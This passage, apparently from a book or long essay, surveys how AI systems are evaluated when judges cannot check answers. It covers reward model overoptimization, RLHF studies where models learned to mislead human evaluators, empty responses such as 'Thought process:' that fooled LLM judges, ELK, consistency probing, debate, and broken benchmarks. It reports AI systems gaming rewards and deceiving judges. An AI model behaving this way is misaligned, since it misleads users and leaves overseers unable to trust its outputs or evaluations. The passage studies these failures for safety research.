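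Bastounis and colleagues apply related results to translation. A textbook can describe a number without proving that it exists, and deciding in general whether such numbers exist is harder than deciding whether programs stop. They conclude that no AI system can tell, in every case, when it should refuse to translate. The theorem is sound, but a translator can instead write "suppose that this number exists" into the formal statement, so that readers can see nobody has proved it. The practical danger is a translator that hides the assumption, as the function that returned 0 did.

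Most claims that people care about aren't theorems. Lean could check every calculation in a trial of magnesium tablets for migraine, but the patients' diaries would be assumptions, and a calculation can be valid even if the diaries are faulty.

### A pattern that each predictor misses

For claims about the world, we might want a mechanical method that learns from experience. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any such method fails to learn some patterns. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal rule.

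For any program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit, there is a computable sequence on which every prediction is wrong. We can compute this sequence by running the program on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction at each step.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. It first guesses 0, so we write 1. It then guesses 1, so we write 0. The digits are now tied, so it guesses 0 again and we write 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, which is an easy pattern to predict. If a predictor gives probabilities instead, we write whichever digit it gives the lower probability. Its Brier loss is then at least 0.25 every time, so it never does better than someone who always says 50%.

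Another program can predict the troublesome sequence perfectly by running the first predictor and reversing its answers. But this second program has a troublesome sequence of its own, so a meta-inductivist who adds the program to her pool still hasn't covered every pattern.

Nature has no evident reason to produce the sequence that defeats our chosen method, but people may. A paper mill with a copy of a journal's screening software can run it on each draft and revise the paper until the software classifies it as genuine. Putnam's construction also requires running the criterion it defeats, so opponents can't use it against a criterion that takes more computation than they have. This suggests defining a good criterion by the opponents it can withstand.

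### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues defined what it means to have reasonable degrees of belief in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means the reasoner thinks the statement is 70% likely to be true. Each day the reasoner sets prices, and a source called a deductive process publishes more proved statements. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

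On any given day, a trader's holdings have one value for each assignment of true and false to the statements that fits what the source has proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits her prices.

Many sensible properties follow from this condition. For example, the price of each statement must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader would never risk more than the 40 cents it paid for the first share, and its profit would grow without limit.

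Garrabrant and his colleagues prove similar results about what the prices settle on. The prices of statements that the source eventually proves approach $1, and the prices of those it refutes approach $0. Statements that it never settles end up with prices strictly in between, so the reasoner isn't forced into certainty about questions that Gödel's theorem shows the source can't settle. She can also become confident in statements before they are proved. If an efficient program can list a series of statements that all turn out to be provable, their prices approach $1 in step with the list, even if the proofs arrive much later. Otherwise a trader could keep buying them cheaply and collect when the proofs came.

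They also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, combines their strategies into one, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than a tiny amount. Putnam's argument still applies, since the algorithm is a computable predictor. But running it to anticipate its prices would generally take a trader far more time than the definition allows.

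The algorithm is much too slow to use, and the criterion gives no practical guarantee about how soon the prices become sensible. A trader may make a million dollars, as long as its profit doesn't grow without limit. Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days makes no difference to whether a computable market satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could therefore set absurd prices for a billion days and still satisfy it, so nobody can tell from a finite record whether she does. Meta-induction gives weaker protection, since it covers only the methods in the pool, but its user can calculate her maximum excess loss after 1,000 rounds.

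The criterion also takes the source of proofs for granted. The market pays out only according to what that source publishes and has no other way to check whether a theorem is true. If the source were a buggy checker that accepted false theorems, their prices would also rise to $1, and traders could profit by learning to predict the checker's errors.

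## Training AI systems on claims their judges cannot check

When developers train a language model to produce answers that a judge approves of, they also reward any answer that exploits the judge's mistakes. This puts the model in much the same position as the traders who profit from a buggy proof checker. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

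### What the training loop rewards

The usual training loop goes like this.

1. The model receives a question and produces several answers.
2. A judge scores each answer. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which developers have trained to predict human judgements.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely.
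4. The loop starts again with another question.

Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when the scores come from people or from a reward model that imitates them. The algorithm in step 3 uses only the scores, so if a true answer and a false one score equally well, it makes both more likely to the same degree.

Suppose a model answers questions on two medical topics, and a judge approves the answers that sound convincing. On topic A, 30% of the model's answers are correct and convincing, 20% are correct but unconvincing, 5% are wrong but convincing, and 45% are wrong and unconvincing. On topic B, where the truth is often surprising, the figures in the same order are 10%, 40%, 20% and 30%. Each round of training doubles the odds of a convincing answer relative to an unconvincing one. The table shows the result of five rounds.

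| | Answers that are correct | Answers the judge approves | Wrong answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A, before training | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Topic A, after training | 83% | 95% | 78% |
| Topic B, before training | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Topic B, after training | 35% | 93% | 96% |

The judge's standards stay the same throughout training. On topic A the model improves a great deal, but the false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 78% because most of the remaining wrong answers are convincing. A developer who measured the judge's reliability only before training would badly overestimate it afterwards. On topic B the model gets worse while its approval rate triples. Further training would bring accuracy closer to the share of initially approved answers that were correct, 86% for topic A and 33% for topic B.

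The example assumes that the model only shifts between kinds of answer it already gives. Real training can also produce answers that the original model hardly ever gave, and nobody will have tested the judge on those.

### How true scores rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as developers push a reward model's score higher and higher. Their 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, which are weak by today's standards. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and called its score the gold score. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the gold score.

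They optimized by reinforcement learning, and also by a simpler method called best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed these curves closely:

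best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how fast the score rises at first, and *β* how strongly it bends downwards. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at 1.0 when *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers lowers the gold score to 0.66, and choosing the best of about 24 million returns it to its starting value, while the proxy score keeps rising.

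Gao, Schulman and Hilton settled on the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. That prediction is much better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards would be. They found less overoptimization with larger reward models and with more data. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same *d*. Under its own assumptions, the regression formula can't explain a falling gold score, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on.

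But the gold score comes from another language model, which OpenAI had trained on people's preferences, so it isn't a measure of truth. If people prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, the gold model probably gives the falsehood a higher score, and the gold score could rise while the answers became less accurate. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model that labelled its training data, but it doesn't measure any gap between those labels and the facts. Outside such an experiment, developers don't have a gold score that is easy to compute, so they can watch the proxy score rise without knowing whether further optimization is making the answers worse.

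One remedy is to collect fresh judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. Under some simplifying assumptions, doing this *k* times adds *βd* ln *k* to the final gold score for reinforcement learning. This keeps the reward model closer to the judges, but it doesn't correct the judges' own mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Its gold standard was again a model's verdict, in this case GPT-4's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that earlier work usually took the proxy as given, and treats the amount of preference data and how far a model may move during training as separate budgets.

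### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes errors harder for real people to spot, which stand-ins for people can't show. It used two tasks that had an answer key.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, who had access to the passage, each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the model's work came from before or after RLHF.

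For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
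|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to harder questions being left over. After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct hardly changed. The trained reading model invented statistics that people found persuasive. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of that set.

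In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. In the reading task, neither reward model received the passage, so neither could tell whether an answer was correct. The model in training couldn't learn to answer correctly because it received only a short extract, which lacked the necessary information in about 87% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

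They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the evaluation by people. They also found that with the newer model, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even when they withheld the missing text again, so the choice of model mattered too. Wen's team told them that it had left the passage out deliberately, because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story either, but the paper doesn't mention this.

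The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the judge normally has the relevant material. But it also makes the reading task a closer match to cases where the judge can't check the answers. The reward model didn't have the passage, so it could reward only what sounded right, and people who did have the passage then accepted more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues themselves call the underlying risk plausible.

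### AI judges that accept empty answers

Developers often use a language model as the judge, and for subjects such as mathematics they can give it the correct answer to compare with. Even then, the judge can accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

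They then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a single colon, on a range of judges. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run, accepted them 51% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. GPT-4o did worse on some other tests, accepting punctuation-only responses up to 35% of the time. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates don't carry over to current ones.

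Even a low error rate in the judge can matter in training. If a trick fools the judge 4% of the time, a model that can solve half of the problems in some area gains little from using it there. On problems the model can never solve, the trick is rewarded more often than an honest attempt, so training favours it mostly on those problems.

To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled them wrong, and added them to an existing training set of 160,000 examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses and still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers. The repair worked because people could tell that an empty response, such as a colon, isn't a solution. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge didn't reliably help.

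Some developers score features that usually accompany good work instead of asking a judge about the whole answer. To see what would go wrong, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. Its accuracy dropped from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The answer was supposed to be on the last line, and responses grew until they hit the length limit, so some or all of the drop may have come from answers being cut off.

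The citations are better evidence about imitation. After training, the model cited about ten times as many cases as before. In a smaller sample, Sahoo and Shenk extracted twelve case names, and all twelve passed an automatic check of their form, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Sahoo and Shenk didn't check the names against a case database, so nobody knows how many were invented, and at least one may be a shortened form of a genuine citation. They recommend rewarding only citations that a database confirms. They also designed a score to detect responses with style but no substance, but it depended mostly on length, one of the features they were rewarding. After training, the score was close to its maximum for nearly every response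 and didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The study used one small model, one training run and a reward that ignored correctness entirely, so a collapse of some sort was likely.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

Researchers could recognise all of these failures because they could check an answer key or see at a glance that something was wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, considers what to do when people can do neither.

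"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine.

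To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a robber has tampered with it, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So developers could train a further component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

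- A *direct translator* works out from the predictor's calculations what is happening in the vault, and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Label people would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
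| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding the third case to the training data would make things worse, because people would label it incorrectly. Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabel 50 cases out of 10,000, a direct translator disagrees with 50 labels and a perfect human simulator disagrees with none, so training would favour the simulator.

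This is the problem of the criterion in a training set. Developers can't tell which reporter they have without the true answers to some questions that people can't check, and they built the reporter to get those answers.

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator. They find it plausible at first sight that a direct translator would be the natural result, since the predictor already does most of the computation it needs. But they want a method that succeeds even in the worst case, so they have a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a possible situation in which it fails. Arguably, a method that fails only in contrived situations would still be worth having. They also favour installing more cameras, which would help, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an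 AI system finds ways round them.

### Choosing the answers that fit together

If people can't supply true answers, perhaps a program can look for some other property of truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and run both versions through a language model. They record the activations, which are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the text. A simple formula called a probe turns the activations into two probabilities: *p*, that the "Yes" version is true, and *q*, that the "No" version is. Without using any correct answers, they adjust the probe to make the average of

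(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

as low as possible. The first part penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25.

The two versions are easiest to tell apart by the words "Yes" and "No", so Burns and his colleagues first subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". The resulting probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, averaged over six models and ten sets of questions.

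The penalty stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout. The same ambiguity arose when we worked out three reviewers' accuracies from their agreement, and here too one reliable outside fact would settle it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) shows that the problem is much larger, because arbitrary features also satisfy the consistency test. For example, a probe could call "Yes" true whenever the question contains the letter *m*, and call "No" true otherwise. It would always give one answer a 1 and the other a 0, so its penalty would be zero.

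A simple probe can't read every feature from the activations, which rules out some of these rivals. But when Farquhar and his colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method tended to detect the word instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, it tended to detect what Alice thought. Alice's opinions are about as consistent as the truth, since anyone who thinks a film review is positive also thinks it isn't negative. A human simulator could pass the test for the same reason.

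The method therefore relies on an assumption instead of an answer key. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the method works only if what the model knows is the most prominent consistent feature left. Developers can test this on questions whose answers they know, but a different feature may be the most prominent on questions whose answers they don't know.

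*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea from pairs of statements to a whole collection, using a method called internal coherence maximization.

1. A pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had training on the task, labels every claim true or false.
2. Where labels contradict one another, a program replaces them with the most probable combination that is consistent.
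3. It splits the claims into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and the copy relabels the group that it didn't see.
4. It removes any new contradictions, merges the groups, and repeats the process.

The method looks for labels that predict one another and do not contradict one another. Both requirements are needed. If the model labelled every claim true, the labels would predict one another perfectly, but some of them would contradict each other.

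*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched the performance of models trained on correct labels. The paper attributes this to the methods favouring the answers that a pretrained model finds most probable when taken together. It notes that this step uses no labels, but that the whole process is only partly unsupervised because the model first learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing contains much of the information that the labels would have provided. Instead of labels, the methods rely on the assumption that the labelling the pretrained model finds most coherent is also the correct one.

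Small differences in coherence add up over a large collection. Suppose 100 claims about migraine remedies can be labelled consistently either by what the evidence supports or by what a believer in natural remedies would say. If the model gives each label an average probability of 95% in one scheme and 90% in the other, the first scheme as a whole is about 220 times as probable. If the believer's scheme has the 95% average, the method will strongly favour it. Like a coherentist who learns everything from other people's reports, the model has no observations of its own that could count against a consistent set of false labels.

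The successful tests also used questions for which somebody had correct labels. A model that predicts what well-informed people believe would score about as well on these questions as one that reports the truth, so we can't tell from the tests which of the two the method finds.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Developers can help the judge rather than look for a pattern in the answers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides which answer is right. Training rewards the winner, which gives each model an incentive to expose the other's errors.

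In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions far too large for her to check alone. Suppose a model claims that a calculation with a million steps ends in 7, and the judge has time to check one step. She asks the model for the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and an opponent who can do the calculation can point to it. They then split that half and repeat the process. After twenty rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. An honest model is safe because every step it might have to defend is correct.

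In a debate, the opponent of a false claim has to know which part of the argument for it contains the error. But the debater defending it can choose an argument with a hundred parts in which nobody, including the opponent, can find the faulty one. The opponent can then say only that some part must be wrong, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

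Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only gives each part a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two models debate that part in the same way.

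Suppose an estimator has good reason to think a conclusion is false but can't find the flaw in the hundred-part argument for it. The estimator can give each part a probability of 99%. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. To win, the prover would have to show that 99% is too low for some part, which is hard if the estimate is reasonable. But an honest prover with a sound hundred-part argument would also struggle to win, because each part needs a probability of about 99.9% for the whole to reach 90%, and a judge can hardly tell 99% from 99.9%.

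To guarantee that true claims win, Brown-Cohen and his colleagues therefore assume stability, roughly that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat incorrect arguments, but the protocol may also reject some correct ones to keep false acceptances down. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that success in debate leads to an honest AI system only under further assumptions about how developers train and use it.

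Debate in general replaces the answer key with the assumption that exposing a falsehood to the particular judge is easier than convincing that judge of one. Because this is a claim about judges, researchers have tried to test it.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. They compared it with naive judges, who answered without help, and with "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer that was wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% for naive human judges. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, compared with 48% for naive AI judges.

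As the theory predicts, judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained the most. However, the researchers made debaters more persuasive mainly by generating many arguments and picking the best, not by training them to win. A program also marked which quotations came from the story, so the judges had some facts that no debater could dispute.

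*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, without a hidden text of this kind, debate hasn't consistently beaten judges who answer on their own. In the paper's own experiments, which also had no hidden text, debaters argued over little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge answered before and after reading a debate. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general view of the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

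When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. That is only a little better than a coin toss, and the increase wasn't statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that corrections carry over to related questions. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a group, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one.

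These experiments measure how debate affects a judge's accuracy at one point in time. For training, it matters more whether the judge stays accurate while a model learns to win. The Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this on competition mathematics. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

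| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while rewards kept rising, much as in the experiments of 2022. Developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so this stability makes the critic more useful than the two extra points suggest.

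The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every case, because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Researchers can see without an answer key that a critic is winning almost every case, but they needed one to confirm that the word limit had made the solutions more accurate.

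*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for debate's mixed record. On programming and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In two pairings of models where debate didn't help, the judge checked far less for itself after a critic had spoken. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

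The paper suggests testing before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies the claims it is given. Developers can observe whether the judge verifies claims on any task. But they can compare the critic with the judge only on problems with known answers, where debate is least needed, so they have to assume that the result also holds for problems nobody can check.

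## Specifying standards for evaluating AI systems

Developers test whether a critic or a judge is reliable by trying it on problems with known answers. But somebody has to choose those problems, write down the answers and decide what a good result would show. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, has five parts, and its designers make an assumption at each one.

| Part | Example from a programming benchmark | What the designers assume |
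|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Faults that users once reported in real software | The tasks resemble the work people care about |
| Answer key | Hidden tests that a repaired program must pass | Programs pass if, and only if, the repair is correct |
| Grader | A computer that runs the tests | The model can't interfere with the tests or look them up |
| Scoring rule | One point for each task solved, otherwise nothing | A wrong answer is no worse than no answer |
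| Inference | "This model is a capable programmer" | Success on these tasks carries over to others |

A benchmark score is a proxy criterion for whether a model has some ability. If one of the assumptions linking the score to the ability fails, a model can score well without the ability or badly despite having it.

### Hidden tests that reject correct programs

The programming benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from twelve open-source projects. In each case, a user reported a bug, and a programmer fixed it and wrote tests for the fix. The model receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its fix counts as correct if it passes the programmer's tests and some older ones that check that the rest of the code still works.

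OpenAI suspected early on that some of these tests were unfair. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as a new benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* called these tasks "non-problematic", and AI companies began reporting their scores on them whenever they released a model.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's recheck of the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

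In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't include. One task was based on a report that a program for drawing diagrams ignored a certain kind of label. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the report doesn't mention, so a fix that does the same job under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked for fixes to three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

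Eighty-two tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that made every repair correctly but couldn't guess what the tests required would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further improvement.

The audit was designed to find tests that are too strict, so it reviewed tasks that models had failed. Tests that accept faulty programs would mostly be among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't review, because models can pass those tests with wrong answers.

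The unfair tests also helped to expose another problem, which is that a model can pass by recalling details of the solution from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify, so passing suggests that the model had seen it before. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

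To look for more of this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks over up to fifteen turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original solutions or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's reference number. OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores.

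### The replacement benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and various models' attempts. OpenAI then had two groups review the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, for a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they counted 249, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. These figures don't contradict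 one another, because a task can be broken without being unsolvable and the result depends on the definition, as it does with the replication rates in biomedicine.

The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. Only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count, and only 482 by the engineers'. Each of these models must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

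The faults therefore pushed scores in both directions. A model that scored 80.3% could have a true score above or below that, and correcting the reported score would require reviewing the model's individual answers.

### A mathematics key that was 42% wrong

Mathematics should be easier to mark than software, since a problem whose answer is a single number needs no hidden tests. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned a set of very hard problems of this kind, called FrontierMath, from professional mathematicians. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it assumed 10% to be cautious and said that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

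In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the set thoroughly and found errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

The errors may explain a puzzling result from the year before. In October 2025 Epoch pooled more than a hundred runs by many models on the three easier tiers and found that, between them, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Further attempts helped less and less, and Epoch guessed that the models of the time would never get past 70%, however often they tried. But the later review corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had been sound. The two percentages probably match partly by coincidence, since some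 faulty problems may still have had the right answer in the key, and models have also improved. Still, many problems that looked too hard for AI may have been impossible to get right because the key was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of the same tiers, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, and the 7% estimate was honest. Few people outside the project could have corrected the estimate, because Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that models couldn't memorise them. Even the public examples didn't get much scrutiny. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first sample problem Epoch had published contained a meaningless formula, which apparently nobody had reported before. The problem's author agreed.

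### When the model being graded corrects the key

OpenAI and Epoch both used AI systems to find faults in tests they use to grade AI systems. This practice has a reasonable basis, although it may look circular, and it works better as the models improve.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A weak model that answers 30% of questions correctly, and never gives the same wrong answer as the key, disagrees with the key on all 100 faulty questions and on 630 others. A reviewer would have to read all 730 to find the key's errors, which make up only 14% of the disagreements. A strong model that answers 95% correctly disagrees on the same 100 questions but on only 45 others, so the reviewer has 145 questions to read, and the key is wrong on 69% of them.

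In this procedure, the model's answers indicate where the key may be wrong, and a person then decides which is right. Checking a suspected error is usually much easier than finding it unaided. It may take a long time to notice that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`, but any programmer can confirm it once somebody has pointed it out. Evaluators use the key to correct the model on most questions and the model to correct the key on some, much as people use judgements and principles to correct each other in reflective equilibrium. Unlike in reflective equilibrium, a third party can check the disputed cases.

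Reviewers who check only the answers that disagree with the key will miss any errors the model shares with it. The model and the question writer may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook, or the model may have learned the answer from the key itself. Reviewing only disagreements also tends to raise the model's score, because it turns some apparent failures into successes but leaves undeserved successes unchanged. To catch those, reviewers would need to read a random sample of the answers marked correct.

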